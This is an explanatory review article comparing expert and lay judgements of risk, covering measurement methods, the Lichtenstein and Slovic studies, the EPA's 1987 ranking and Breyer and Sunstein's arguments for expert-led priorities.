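# Expert and Lay Judgements of Risk and Policy Options: When They Agree and When They Differ

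## What is being compared, and how agreement is measured

Expert and lay judgements of risk are the answers that specialists and ordinary people give when researchers ask both groups how dangerous something is, what will happen, or what a government should do about it. Psychologists began comparing the two in earnest in the 1970s, and economists, regulators and forecasting researchers have since joined them. The results matter to public agencies because they write rules on expert advice but answer to voters who sometimes disagree with it. *Risk Perception*, Hammitt's slides for a European Commission meeting, lists nuclear power and hazardous-waste sites as cases where laypeople see more risk than experts do, and avian flu, hurricanes and dietary supplements as cases where they see less.

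Whether a study finds a gap between expert and lay judgements, and how wide that gap is, depends a good deal on its questions, participants and scoring method.

### Size, priority and choice

Studies often conflate three separate questions: how large a harm is, which hazard deserves attention first, and which option a government should choose. The size of a harm is a quantity, at least in principle. Priority also depends on how much anyone can do about the hazard and what that would cost. The choice between options depends on all of these factors and on what people want.

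A ranking of harms can easily become a ranking of priorities and then, by implication, a budget, as it did at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 1987 the agency's experts ranked 31 environmental problems and put indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, at the top together with workers' exposure to chemicals. In opinion polls from about the same time, the public put chemical waste disposal and water pollution first. According to Ann Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions*, a scientific advisory board then told the EPA to aim at the greatest opportunities for reducing risk. The agency took this to mean that if radon was the largest risk and the most reducible, it should come first, which implied that the government should spend at least as much on radon as on Superfund, its programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites. A citizen could accept the experts' view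 of radon and still reject that budget, perhaps because householders can reduce radon themselves by ventilating the cellar but have no such remedy for a waste dump.

Some researchers ask about risk and policy separately. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to assess four real biology projects whose results someone might misuse. Participants rated each project's risk from 1 to 5, then said which of eight precautions they would recommend, from extra training to stopping the work. The correlation between a person's risk rating and the number of precautions they recommended was 0.49, so the ratings account for only about a quarter of the variation in that number. Among the students, 29% thought researchers in the field were too cautious, while none of the reviewers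 did, yet the students recommended more precautions per project (3.61 on average, against 2.43).

Even the size of a harm can be measured in more than one way. Hammitt compares a technology that will certainly kill 101 people with another that will almost certainly kill one but has a 1% chance of killing 1,000. The first is about nine times worse when measured by expected deaths, since the second has an expected toll of 11, but the second is about ten times worse when measured by the worst case. Two experts with identical data can therefore rank the technologies in opposite orders. Bostrom counts such differences over how to combine probability and harm among the ordinary reasons why experts disagree with each other.

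### Who counts as an expert, and who as a layperson

An expert is someone with professional training or a research record in the subject being judged. A layperson, or non-expert, is someone without such training, whatever their general education. For example, a professor of toxicology is a layperson when the subject is bridges.

In practice, studies have used the term "expert" loosely. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) reviews comparisons whose experts were toxicologists, nuclear scientists, computer scientists, safety managers on North Sea oil platforms and life-insurance underwriters. In the most influential comparison, which Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein published in 1985, 15 experts judged 30 hazards, including mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans, although nobody has professional knowledge of all 30.

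People are usually called experts because of their post or their colleagues' esteem, and seldom because they have shown that their judgements turn out to be right. Wright and colleagues point out that trainee underwriters earn good marks for agreeing with senior underwriters. This procedure would pass on the seniors' mistakes along with their skill.

The size of the gap between expert and public opinion can depend heavily on which specialists are surveyed. In *Scientists versus Regulators*, Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues (2014) surveyed 404 North American specialists in nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. Among the scientists and engineers who develop the materials, 81% thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 66% of scientists who study the materials' safety and 58% of government regulators. The regulators were also the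 most likely to answer "don't know".

It also matters whether "expert" means academics in general or specialists in the exact subject. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2026) found that academics forecast the results of social-science studies more accurately than non-academics, but found no further gain from expertise in the study's field.

Lay samples vary just as much. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) used 111 people who had answered an advertisement in a university newspaper and 77 members of the local League of Women Voters, whom the researchers regarded as among the best-informed citizens in town. *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* (Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues, 2026) compared 127 economics professors with a representative sample of about 6,200 German adults. Other researchers hire workers from online task platforms.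 Students are young and well educated, so their judgements may be closer to the experts' than the general public's are. A national sample avoids that problem but differs from most expert panels in age, sex and education as well as in knowledge, so a gap between their judgements may have little to do with expertise.

Trainees fall between experts and laypeople. In *Aviation Risk Perception*, Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004) compared 36 Turkish military helicopter pilots, who averaged 2,412 flying hours, with 28 candidates, who averaged 55. They called the candidates novices rather than laypeople, reasoning that a layperson is someone who is not being trained in the subject.

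### Levels, order and accuracy

Two groups show level agreement when they give similar estimates of a quantity, such as deaths per year or the size of a policy's effect. They show rank agreement when they put the items in a similar order, even if their numbers differ. Both are distinct from accuracy, which is how close an estimate is to a recorded outcome.

The usual measure of rank agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). For n items without ties the formula is

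ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between the two ranks of one item and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Suppose experts rank five hazards 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and laypeople rank the same five 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1 in size, and their squares add up to 4. With n = 5 the denominator is 5 × 24 = 120, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

That is close agreement for many purposes, but the two groups disagree about which hazard comes first, which may be the only thing a ministry wants to know. The formula gives a swap at the top of the list the same weight as a swap at the bottom. A high score on a short list can also arise by chance. Five items have 120 possible orders, and 8 of those score 0.8 or higher against any given ranking, so a random order would score that high about one time in fifteen.

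Lay estimates can also have a perfect rank correlation with recorded rates and still be very inaccurate. The table lists five causes of death and their recorded US rates, both taken from Lichtenstein and colleagues, alongside estimates from an invented lay group. The invented errors follow the pattern the researchers found in real people, who overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones.

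| Cause of death | Recorded deaths per 100 million people a year | Invented lay estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 1 | 200 | 200 times too high |
| Tornado | 44 | 880 | 20 times too high |
| Homicide | 9,200 | 13,800 | 1.5 times too high |
| Stroke | 102,000 | 20,400 | 5 times too low |
| Heart disease | 360,000 | 36,000 | 10 times too low |

These people rank the causes of death in the correct order, so ρ is 1. Yet they believe that heart disease kills fewer than three times as many people as homicide, when the true ratio is about 39. Their judgement is as good as the official statistics for deciding which of the two kills more, but using it to divide a budget in proportion to deaths would give heart disease far too little relative to homicide.

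Real groups can also rank risks well while misjudging their level. In *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) asked underwriters and students to judge how likely life-threatening events were. Both groups ordered the events fairly well but overestimated their likelihood. The choice of measure can even determine whether experts appear more accurate than non-experts. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) found that academic experts were better than non-experts at forecasting how well 15 ways of motivating people would work, but not when the forecasts were scored only on order.

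Agreement between two groups doesn't show that either is right, because comparing them with each other can't reveal an error they share. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews a tournament in which specialists gave a median forecast of $3.50 per kilogram for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Superforecasters, who are selected for their record of unusually accurate forecasts and not for knowledge of the subject, gave $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50, so both groups were at least $3 too low, though their forecasts were only $1 apart.

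### Group averages and individual people

Most published studies compare group averages, which can hide wide disagreement within a group. Greene and colleagues asked experts and students what percentage of current synthetic biology research has the potential for misuse. The experts' mean answer was 46% and the students' was 48%, but individual experts' answers ranged from 3% to 100%. The standard deviation of the experts' answers, the usual measure of spread, was about 30 percentage points, compared with a two-point gap between the group means. The similar means do not show that experts and students hold the same view, because the experts did not share one view.

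A real gap between averages can likewise be smaller than the spread within each group. On a scale from 0 to 100, the experienced helicopter pilots in Thomson and colleagues' study rated the risk of birdstrikes at 30.3 on average, and the trainees rated it at 46.3. The difference is statistically significant, but experience only weakly predicts an individual's rating. The standard deviations were 23.3 for the pilots and 25.8 for the trainees, so if the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen pilot would rate the risk higher than a randomly chosen trainee about one time in three.

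Averaging also changes how accurate a group appears. Thomson and colleagues correlated each person's ratings of 13 kinds of incident with how often those incidents had occurred. The mean of these individual correlations was 0.29 for pilots and −0.04 for trainees. Averaging the ratings before correlating them gives higher figures. The published mean ratings correlate with the same accident record at about 0.47 for pilots and 0.26 for trainees. Individual trainees' ratings were therefore, on average, almost unrelated to how common the incidents were, but the group's mean ratings were weakly related to it.

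A crowd average is the mean of many people's judgements, and it is usually more accurate than most of the individuals in the crowd. Averaging works when errors fall on both sides of the truth. If the right answer is 100 and two people guess 60 and 120, their average of 90 is closer than either guess. If they guess 120 and 160, the average of 140 beats only the worse guess, and adding a thousand more people with the same leaning would not help. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, the average expert forecast beat 96% of the individual ones. But *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, published by the research institute Resources for the Future, reports that adding more experts made the combined forecast worse when each gave a single number, and better when each gave a range of outcomes with probabilities. The average of a thousand laypeople may well beat a single specialist without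 showing that laypeople know more, so a fair test compares crowds with crowds or individuals with individuals.

### What the answers are checked against

Some studies compare judgements with a statistical record. Lichtenstein and colleagues used US health statistics for 1968 to 1973, and noted that even these "true" frequencies were estimates. A record can contain too few events, or measure something other than what people were asked to judge. Three of the 13 helicopter incidents, including birdstrikes, had a recorded frequency of zero. The pilots had also rated "riskiness", and at any given frequency they tended to give higher ratings to the incidents they thought more likely to injure or kill. Part of the apparent inaccuracy in their 0.29 is probably a sensible response to a question about more than frequency.

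Other researchers compare predictions with a measured outcome. Grewenig and colleagues asked professors and members of the public to predict what share of respondents in a separate German survey would favour higher spending on schools. The professors' average prediction was 65% and the public's was 47%, a difference of 18 percentage points. The actual figure was 77%, so the professors were closer but still 12 points too low.

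Very often there is no known answer to check either group's estimates against. Nobody keeps a register of research that could be misused, so the figures of 46% and 48% for synthetic biology might both be right or both be far off. Most of the classic work on risk did not check estimates this way either. Among studies from before 2002 that compared experts with the public, Wright and colleagues could find only one that had checked the accuracy of both groups' estimates of how large the risks were.

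Because there is so little to check the judgements against, researchers have interpreted the comparisons in four ways. Some hold that laypeople misjudge the size of risks and that the expert ranking should prevail. Others reply that laypeople are judging more than expected deaths, including qualities such as whether a danger is involuntary or could kill many people at once. Psychologists measure these qualities by having people rate many hazards on many scales. *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed nine studies and concluded that there was little evidence that the two groups differed or that experts were more accurate. Still others would have experts describe the harms and laypeople decide which of them matter most.

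## The case for expert ranking: laypeople misjudge how large risks are

The argument for following the expert ranking starts with limited budgets. Money a government spends on reducing a small risk can't go towards reducing a large one. Specialists know the figures for deaths and damage better than the public does. If officials follow public alarm instead, some people will die whom the same budget could have saved.

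Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency can spend $100 million either on cleaning up an abandoned dump, which would prevent two deaths, or on sealing houses against radon, which would prevent 100. If it chooses the dump because voters fear the dump more, 98 more people die. Nobody will know who those people were, but the families beside the dump can be identified and can talk to reporters. Supporters of expert ranking therefore doubt that elections will correct the mistake.

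In the late 1970s, the scientists Cohen and Lee ranked hazards by how much each one shortens the average life, and thought society's priorities should follow roughly the same order. They complained that several major problems got very little attention while some minor ones, especially those involving radiation, got a great deal (quoted in Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, *Facts vs. Fears*, 1980).

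In 1996, Tammy Tengs and John Graham examined 185 life-saving measures in the United States. Their much-cited estimate was that the country could save about 60,000 more lives a year by moving the same money to the most cost-effective measures. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling later objected that many of the environmental rules in their data had never taken effect, so no money was being spent on them that could be moved. Even if the estimate is correct, it counts the lives lost because money is poorly allocated, and public fear is only one possible cause of that.

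Strictly, the argument supports ranking remedies, which can give a different order from ranking hazards. Hammitt, in *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis*, imagines three risks, A, B and C, in descending order of size. If an extra dollar does most to reduce C and least to reduce B, the money should go to C first, then A, then B. Ranking remedies takes much more information than ranking hazards, including whether each remedy creates new risks. Ranking hazards is a usable shortcut if the largest ones are also the cheapest to reduce.

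### What people believe about causes of death

Much of the evidence that laypeople misjudge the size of risks comes from a 1978 study of lethal events by Lichtenstein and colleagues. In the first experiment, students and League of Women Voters members read 106 pairs of causes of death, drawn from a list of 41. For each pair, they said which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the coming year, and how many times more likely.

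The students picked the more common cause of death in 71% of pairs and the League members in 77%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Both groups generally chose correctly when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, but often failed when the two were closer. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke. Both groups did much worse at estimating how many times more likely one cause was than the other. The median student was wrong by a factor of 22.5 on average, and the median League member by a factor of 17.6.

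In another experiment, 74 people estimated the yearly number of US deaths from each cause. As a guide, the researchers gave some of them the true figure for motor-vehicle accidents (50,000) and the others the true figure for electrocution (1,000). The table shows average estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers) from the group given the motor-vehicle figure.

| Cause of death | Recorded US deaths a year | Average lay estimate |
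|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |
| All disease | 1,740,450 | 80,779 |

This group tended to overestimate deaths from causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimate deaths from more common causes. People who had the electrocution figure gave lower estimates for most causes, and they switched from overestimating to underestimating at around 250 deaths a year.

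Participants ranked the causes of death far more accurately than they estimated the number of deaths. Excluding smallpox, which killed nobody, and motor-vehicle accidents, whose toll the participants already knew, the estimates in Lichtenstein and colleagues' full table have a rank correlation of about 0.94 with the recorded deaths. But the causes differed in frequency by a factor of more than a million, so somebody who knew only that botulism and lightning kill fewer people than cancer does would also score well. These judgements would be little help to an agency choosing between two hazards of similar size.

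Participants also gave much higher estimates for some causes of death than for others of similar frequency. They thought homicide killed about four times as many people as diabetes, when diabetes actually killed twice as many. They still put homicide at less than half its true toll, so they overestimated it only relative to other common causes. Lichtenstein and colleagues attributed such errors partly to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The local newspaper had reported nearly ten times as many deaths from homicide as from suicide, although suicide was more common. The researchers then explained these biases to a new group and asked its members to correct for them, but this made no difference. In that group, 54% of answers improved on the original average, compared with 52% in a group that had heard no explanation.

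The availability explanation has less support than the basic finding. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the original data together with later data from Germany and Switzerland. In all three countries the media gave dramatic causes of death more coverage than their frequency warranted. But people reliably overestimated dramatic causes relative to quiet ones only in the original American data, and the combined data suggested no such difference. His further analyses suggest that people draw more on deaths in their own social circle than on the news. Because he compared ranks, his result does not affect the basic finding about rare and common causes, but it does weaken the popular claim that sensational news misleads the government by misleading the public.

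The numerical errors also depend heavily on how researchers word the question. In *Judged Lethality*, Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983) asked people in four mathematically equivalent ways how deadly various conditions were. People ranked the conditions similarly whichever way they were asked, and fairly close to the statistical order, but their absolute estimates varied enormously. In an earlier report of this work, people who estimated the death rate of influenza directly gave an average of 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. Others were told that 80 million people catch it in a normal year and were asked how many die. Their average estimate was 4,800 deaths, or 6 per 100,000 cases. Some of the apparent ignorance about risk is probably difficulty with very large and very small numbers.

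The 1978 study also had no expert group, and Lichtenstein and colleagues warned that experts who rely on memory and common sense may be prone to the same biases.

### Thirty hazards and fifteen experts

In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared how experts and laypeople judged the risks of 30 hazards. The laypeople were League of Women Voters members, college students and members of the Active Club, a community-service organisation of business and professional people. The 15 experts all assessed risk professionally, though later critics objected that the panel was small and mixed. Everyone ordered the hazards from least to most risky, gave the least risky one a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a hazard scored 200 was judged 20 times as risky as the one scored 10.

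The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30. The last column of the table gives the correlation between each group's average ratings and those estimates.

| Group | Nuclear power (rank of 30) | X-rays (rank of 30) | Surgery (rank of 30) | Correlation with annual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Women Voters | 1 | 22 | 10 | 0.62 |
| Students | 1 | 17 | 11 | 0.50 |
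| Active Club | 8 | 24 | 9 | 0.56 |
| Experts | 20 | 7 | 5 | 0.92 |

Two of the three lay groups ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items, while the experts ranked it below swimming and bicycles. All three lay groups ranked X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, as less risky than the experts did. The lay groups also disagreed with each other. The Active Club rated pesticides and spray cans much safer than the other two groups did, and the students ranked swimming the least risky item, while the experts ranked it tenth riskiest.

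For supporters of expert ranking, the correlations are the important result. If policy should follow the number of people killed, the experts' ratings are an excellent guide and the laypeople's are a mediocre one. But the experts' correlation of 0.92 does not show how well they estimate unknown death tolls. The researchers concluded that the experts treated risk as another word for annual deaths, and people who assess risks for a living had probably seen many of the figures before. Some of the figures also came from experts. Officials count the victims of handguns and airline crashes, but the death toll of nuclear power had to come from uncertain calculations about accidents that had rarely or never happened, so for nuclear power the study partly compares experts' ratings with other experts' estimates.

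Experts can also be overconfident when they have no record to consult. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment would have to be before the clay beneath it gave way. Each engineer gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges did. In 1978 a committee that reviewed the US government's main study of reactor safety was certain that the study's margins of error were too narrow, but could not say by how much. The case for deferring to experts is therefore much stronger for motorcycles and surgery, which have a long record of deaths, than for a new technology.

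### The EPA ranks its own problems

The EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987), which put indoor radon near the top, is the best-known official attempt at such a ranking. It came about because Lee Thomas, who ran the agency, thought that with limited resources it might be wise to give priority to the problems that posed the greatest risks. Frederick Allen, who took part, described the exercise later that year in EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk*.

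About 75 career managers and experts from across the agency compared the 31 problems. They drew up a rough ranking for each of four kinds of harm: cancer, other damage to health, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as damage to materials. They did not try to weight or combine the four. They did not say what the EPA's priorities should be, because those would also depend on the law, the economics, the available technology and what the public wanted. The work took considerable effort, and every participant was surprised by at least some of the findings. The ranking was therefore based on evidence the experts gathered, and it differed from what they would have said beforehand.

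The task force then made what Allen called a rough comparison with Roper Organization polls from between 1984 and 1986, which ranked 15 environmental problems based on the public's answers.

| Problem | EPA experts | Public (rank of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous or chemical waste | Medium or low | 1 |
| Accidents at chemical plants | Medium or low | 3 |
| Outdoor air pollution | High or medium | 4 |
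| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | 6 |
| Pesticides on food | High or medium | 7 |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | 10 |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | 11 |
| Global warming | Low for health, high for ecosystems and welfare | 15 |

Allen thought the most obvious reason for the differences was that the public lacked the experts' information, and he repeated the finding that people exaggerate dramatic dangers and neglect familiar ones. Hazardous waste was the clearest case. The task force had noticed the public's concern and rechecked its ranking. It accepted that waste posed a very serious risk in certain places, but relatively few people lived close enough to be affected. The public partly agreed, since 76% in the Roper polls called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" problem but only 16% thought toxic waste was near enough to their own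 home to threaten their health. Indoor air pollution was the reverse case. Nearly everyone breathes it, but it comes from familiar and useful things, and usually nobody is to blame.

The EPA's actual priorities and legal powers matched the polls better than they matched the task force's ranking. Congress's audit office, the GAO, attributed this partly to the dozen or so separate statutes the agency worked under, which often set different standards and left it little freedom to move effort from one problem to another. Public opinion may have helped to produce those statutes, but the agency could not have followed its experts' ranking just by ignoring the polls.

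The ranking had two weaknesses as a guide to spending. Thomas had asked for the risks that remained under existing controls, so a problem could rank low because the agency was already spending heavily on it, and cutting that spending might move it back up the list. The order also depended on how the task force had divided the problems into categories, and no scientific rule determines the right number of categories. Hammitt points out that air pollution might rank high as a single item, but if analysts split it into ozone, carbon monoxide, soot and so on, some of those items would rank low.

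Later research upheld much of the experts' ranking. The EPA Science Advisory Board's *Reducing Risk* (1990), written by outside scientists, reviewed the ranking using newer data. It placed climate change and the thinning of the ozone layer among the gravest threats to ecosystems, and indoor pollution and workers' exposure to chemicals among the main threats to health. In 2003 the EPA estimated that radon caused about 21,000 lung-cancer deaths a year in the United States. The experts had recognized the danger of global warming when the public had barely noticed it, and if anything they underrated it, since they ranked its effects on human health as low. Allen had predicted that people would rank global warming much higher once they knew more about it, and many later did.

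The experts' ranking has held up less well on other risks. They ranked pesticide residues on food higher than the public did, who placed them in the middle, but in 1996 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that most synthetic chemicals in the American diet were at levels too low to pose an appreciable cancer risk. On hazardous waste, Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti found in 2011 that cleaning up Superfund sites reduced birth defects among babies whose mothers lived nearby by roughly 20 to 25%. This fits the task force's description of a serious local danger with a modest national toll, but it also means that people living near the sites had some reason for alarm.

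### Breyer and Sunstein

Campaigners for compulsory cost-benefit analysis later used *Unfinished Business* to support their case, and two legal scholars built larger proposals on the same kind of evidence. Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, published *Breaking the Vicious Circle* in 1993. In the circle he describes, the public misjudges risks, Congress responds to the alarm with rigid and detailed laws, and regulators who lack firm data fill the gaps with very cautious assumptions. The resulting rules are erratic, which further lowers public confidence and starts the circle again.

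Breyer's best-known example came from a case in his own court about a waste site in New Hampshire. After years of work the site was mostly clean, and the remaining dispute was over spending a further $9.3 million to burn the soil. Children could already eat small amounts of the dirt on 70 days a year without significant harm, and burning the soil would raise that to 245 days. But no children played there, because the site was a swamp. Breyer called this the problem of "the last 10 percent", where an agency tries to eliminate the last of one hazard at enormous cost while larger hazards go unaddressed.

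Breyer proposed a small, prestigious group of civil servants with experience in several agencies and some protection from politics. The group would compare risks across the whole government and shift resources to where they would save the most lives. Breyer knew that this would look undemocratic, but he argued that people come to trust institutions that do a difficult job well, and that an agency that changes course with each scare will not earn that trust.

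Cass Sunstein reached similar conclusions with more attention to psychology. In a 1999 article, he and the economist Timur Kuran described "availability cascades", in which a vivid story makes a danger seem common, people repeat the claim partly because others do, and politicians who doubt it keep quiet. One of their cases was the controversy over Love Canal, a neighbourhood beside a buried chemical dump in New York State. The controversy helped bring about the Superfund law, but they thought the public reaction went far beyond the evidence of harm to residents' health. In *Risk and Reason* (2002), Sunstein recommended cost-benefit analysis as a corrective because it makes officials write down how large a risk is, what reducing it would cost and which new risks the remedy might create.

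Sunstein wanted officials to respect people's considered values but not their factual mistakes, which he thought explained much of the disagreement between laypeople and experts. If he is right, a government that follows its experts is often giving citizens what they would ask for if they knew the figures.

That may not justify moving decisions to experts, because lay error about the size of a risk could equally be a reason to publish the figures and let people reconsider. The failed attempt to correct the lethal-event judgements does not settle the matter, since participants received a warning about bias and a few worked examples, but not the death statistics for the causes they were judging. Slovic and colleagues thought it misguided to remove the public from decisions about risk, even though they had done as much as anyone to document the public's errors.

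### What a death count leaves out

Even a perfect table of deaths would leave out some reasonable concerns about risk. Suppose a waste site gives each of 100 neighbours a 1 in 100 chance of dying from it, while a food additive gives each of a million shoppers a one in a million chance. Each would be expected to cause one death. Someone who understands these numbers may still want the government to deal with the waste site first, because it places a high risk on a few people who did not choose it and may gain nothing from it.

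Averages can also hide what matters to the person at risk. Slovic and colleagues cite a calculation that one take-off or landing in an airliner shortens a passenger's life by 15 minutes on average, although no passenger loses 15 minutes. They also cite a study in which patients facing lung cancer surgery worried as much about dying during the operation as about what it would add to their life expectancy. A table of average years gained would not show the first concern.

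EPA officials conceded the point at the time. Thomas acknowledged in EPA Journal that the public gave great weight to whether a risk was voluntary, familiar or fairly shared, and that his agency's comparison had left these qualities out. Allen went further, writing that many risk experts had come to accept that it was rational to look at risk in broader terms than numbers and probabilities.

The EPA's experts had faced a similar difficulty in their own ranking. They could estimate cancers and damage to wetlands, but they could not tell from their data how much of one was as bad as a given amount of the other, so they left the four lists separate. When states and cities later did their own rankings, many included members of the public. Hammitt thinks they did so because such a ranking depends on people's preferences and values, about which risk assessors have little special knowledge.

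## The case for lay judgement: risk means more than expected deaths

Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, the psychologists who documented lay errors about causes of death, also made the best-known defence of lay judgement. They argue that when people call an activity risky, they are considering more than how many people it will kill, including, for example, whether anyone can control the danger and how well scientists understand it. Their *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (1985) describes this lay notion of risk as much richer than the one most technical experts use.

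### Voluntary and involuntary risks

The starting point is *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), in which the engineer Chauncey Starr assumed that a society finds an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and the deaths it causes by trial, error and correction. On that assumption, accident statistics should show how much risk people will accept for a given benefit. This approach is known as revealed preference. Starr plotted the estimated death rates of several activities against their estimated money value. For the same benefit, people seemed willing to accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, such as food preservatives. The risk they accepted also rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as valuable could be about eight times as dangerous.

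The famous thousandfold figure had very little support. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, traced it to the gap between the lines for voluntary and involuntary risks on Starr's graph. The involuntary line ran through four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so he placed that point arbitrarily. Otway and Cohen left it out and fitted curves to the rest of his data. In their fit, voluntary risk rose with the 1.8 power of benefit and involuntary risk with about the sixth power. The two curves crossed, so no single ratio could describe the distance between them. Starr's estimates of benefit were also uncertain. He valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gave about $100.

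Starr had hedged his results, and Otway and Cohen accepted that personal control probably affects which risks people take, but they objected to his number. They also pointed out that accident records show the actual level of a risk, while people decide based on what they believe the level to be. Fischhoff, Slovic and their colleagues therefore asked people directly.

### From rating scales to a map

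The psychometric method is a way to find the qualities that go with perceived risk. In the first study, published in 1978, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, 76 people in all, judged 30 activities and technologies. Some scored each item for risk and others for benefit. All of them then said how much safer each item would have to become to be acceptable, and rated it on nine scales from 1 to 7.

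In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the procedure with 75 Americans from an online task platform (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). The table gives their participants' average ratings for four of the hazards.

| Quality (1 = not at all, 7 = very much) | Nuclear power | Antibiotics | Commercial aviation | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Harm comes later | 4.4 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
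| Unknown to those exposed | 3.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Unknown to science | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Controllable by those exposed | 2.2 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| Old and familiar | 3.7 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Kills many people at once | 6.0 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| Dreaded | 5.3 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Fatal if something goes wrong | 5.7 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| *Overall risk score (least risky item = 10)* | *64* | *20* | *34* | *20* |

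Across all 30 hazards, those that participants thought were unknown to science were usually also ones they thought were unknown to the people exposed (a correlation of 0.85). Participants usually rated dreaded hazards as likely to kill if something went wrong (0.75), and involuntary ones as offering little control (−0.80).

Because the scales overlap so much, a technique called factor analysis can replace the nine ratings with a few weighted sums of them. If z₁ to z₉ are a hazard's ratings in standard units, its score on a factor is

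F = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + a₉z₉

The technique picks the weights a₁ to a₉ so that the first factor accounts for as much of the variation among hazards as possible. It then picks a second set of weights to account for as much of the remaining variation as possible. In 2013 the first two factors accounted for 47% and 37% of the variation, and a third would have added only 6%.

Researchers name a factor after the scales that correlate with it. "Unknown risk", or unfamiliarity, is higher for harms that are new, delayed and poorly understood. "Dread risk" is higher for harms that are catastrophic, fatal, uncontrollable and frightening at a gut level. Hazards can be mapped by their scores on these two factors. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein place nuclear reactors among the hazards that are both dreaded and unfamiliar, bicycles among those that are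 neither, antibiotics among those that are only unfamiliar, and commercial aviation among those that are only dreaded.

Dread predicts what laypeople call risky better than unfamiliarity does. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier they think it is and the more strictly they want the government to regulate it. Unfamiliarity hardly affected perceived risk in the early studies. In 2013, people gave higher risk scores to the hazards they thought were better known, and this effect was about as strong as that of dread. This research therefore gives little support to the popular summary that people exaggerate the risks of whatever is new to them.

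Experts mostly agreed with laypeople about what the hazards were like. In *Rating the Risks*, the study with 15 experts, all four groups gave similar average ratings on the nine qualities, and nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of nearly all of them. But the experts' risk scores were unrelated to any of these qualities. Experts and laypeople differed over whether the qualities belong in a judgement of risk.

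The map of perceived risk depends on which rating scales the researchers supply. Slovic and colleagues describe a survey in which Earle and Lindell asked open questions about hazardous industrial plants. Nobody mentioned future generations unprompted, though they had seemed important when questionnaires asked about them. Johnson and Tversky asked people how similar hazards were to each other, and participants judged homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the scales were very different from theirs.

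### Death estimates and risk scores come apart

The strongest evidence that laypeople mean more by risk than expected deaths comes from comparing their risk scores with their own estimates of deaths. If they meant only expected deaths, their scores would follow those estimates, even where the estimates were wrong. Slovic and his colleagues asked League members and students how many people each of the 30 activities would kill in an average year. The estimates were somewhat similar to the technical figures, but the risk scores did not closely follow the estimates. The gap was widest for nuclear power, which both groups gave the highest risk score and the lowest death estimate, about 20 a year among League members and 27 among students. Both groups already believed that nuclear power kills very few people in a normal year, so they would have learned nothing new from a leaflet explaining this.

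The researchers then asked how many times more people would die in an especially disastrous year. For most activities, participants expected only two or three times the normal toll. For nuclear power, *Rating the Risks* reports that almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about one in two million in any year for 100 reactors.

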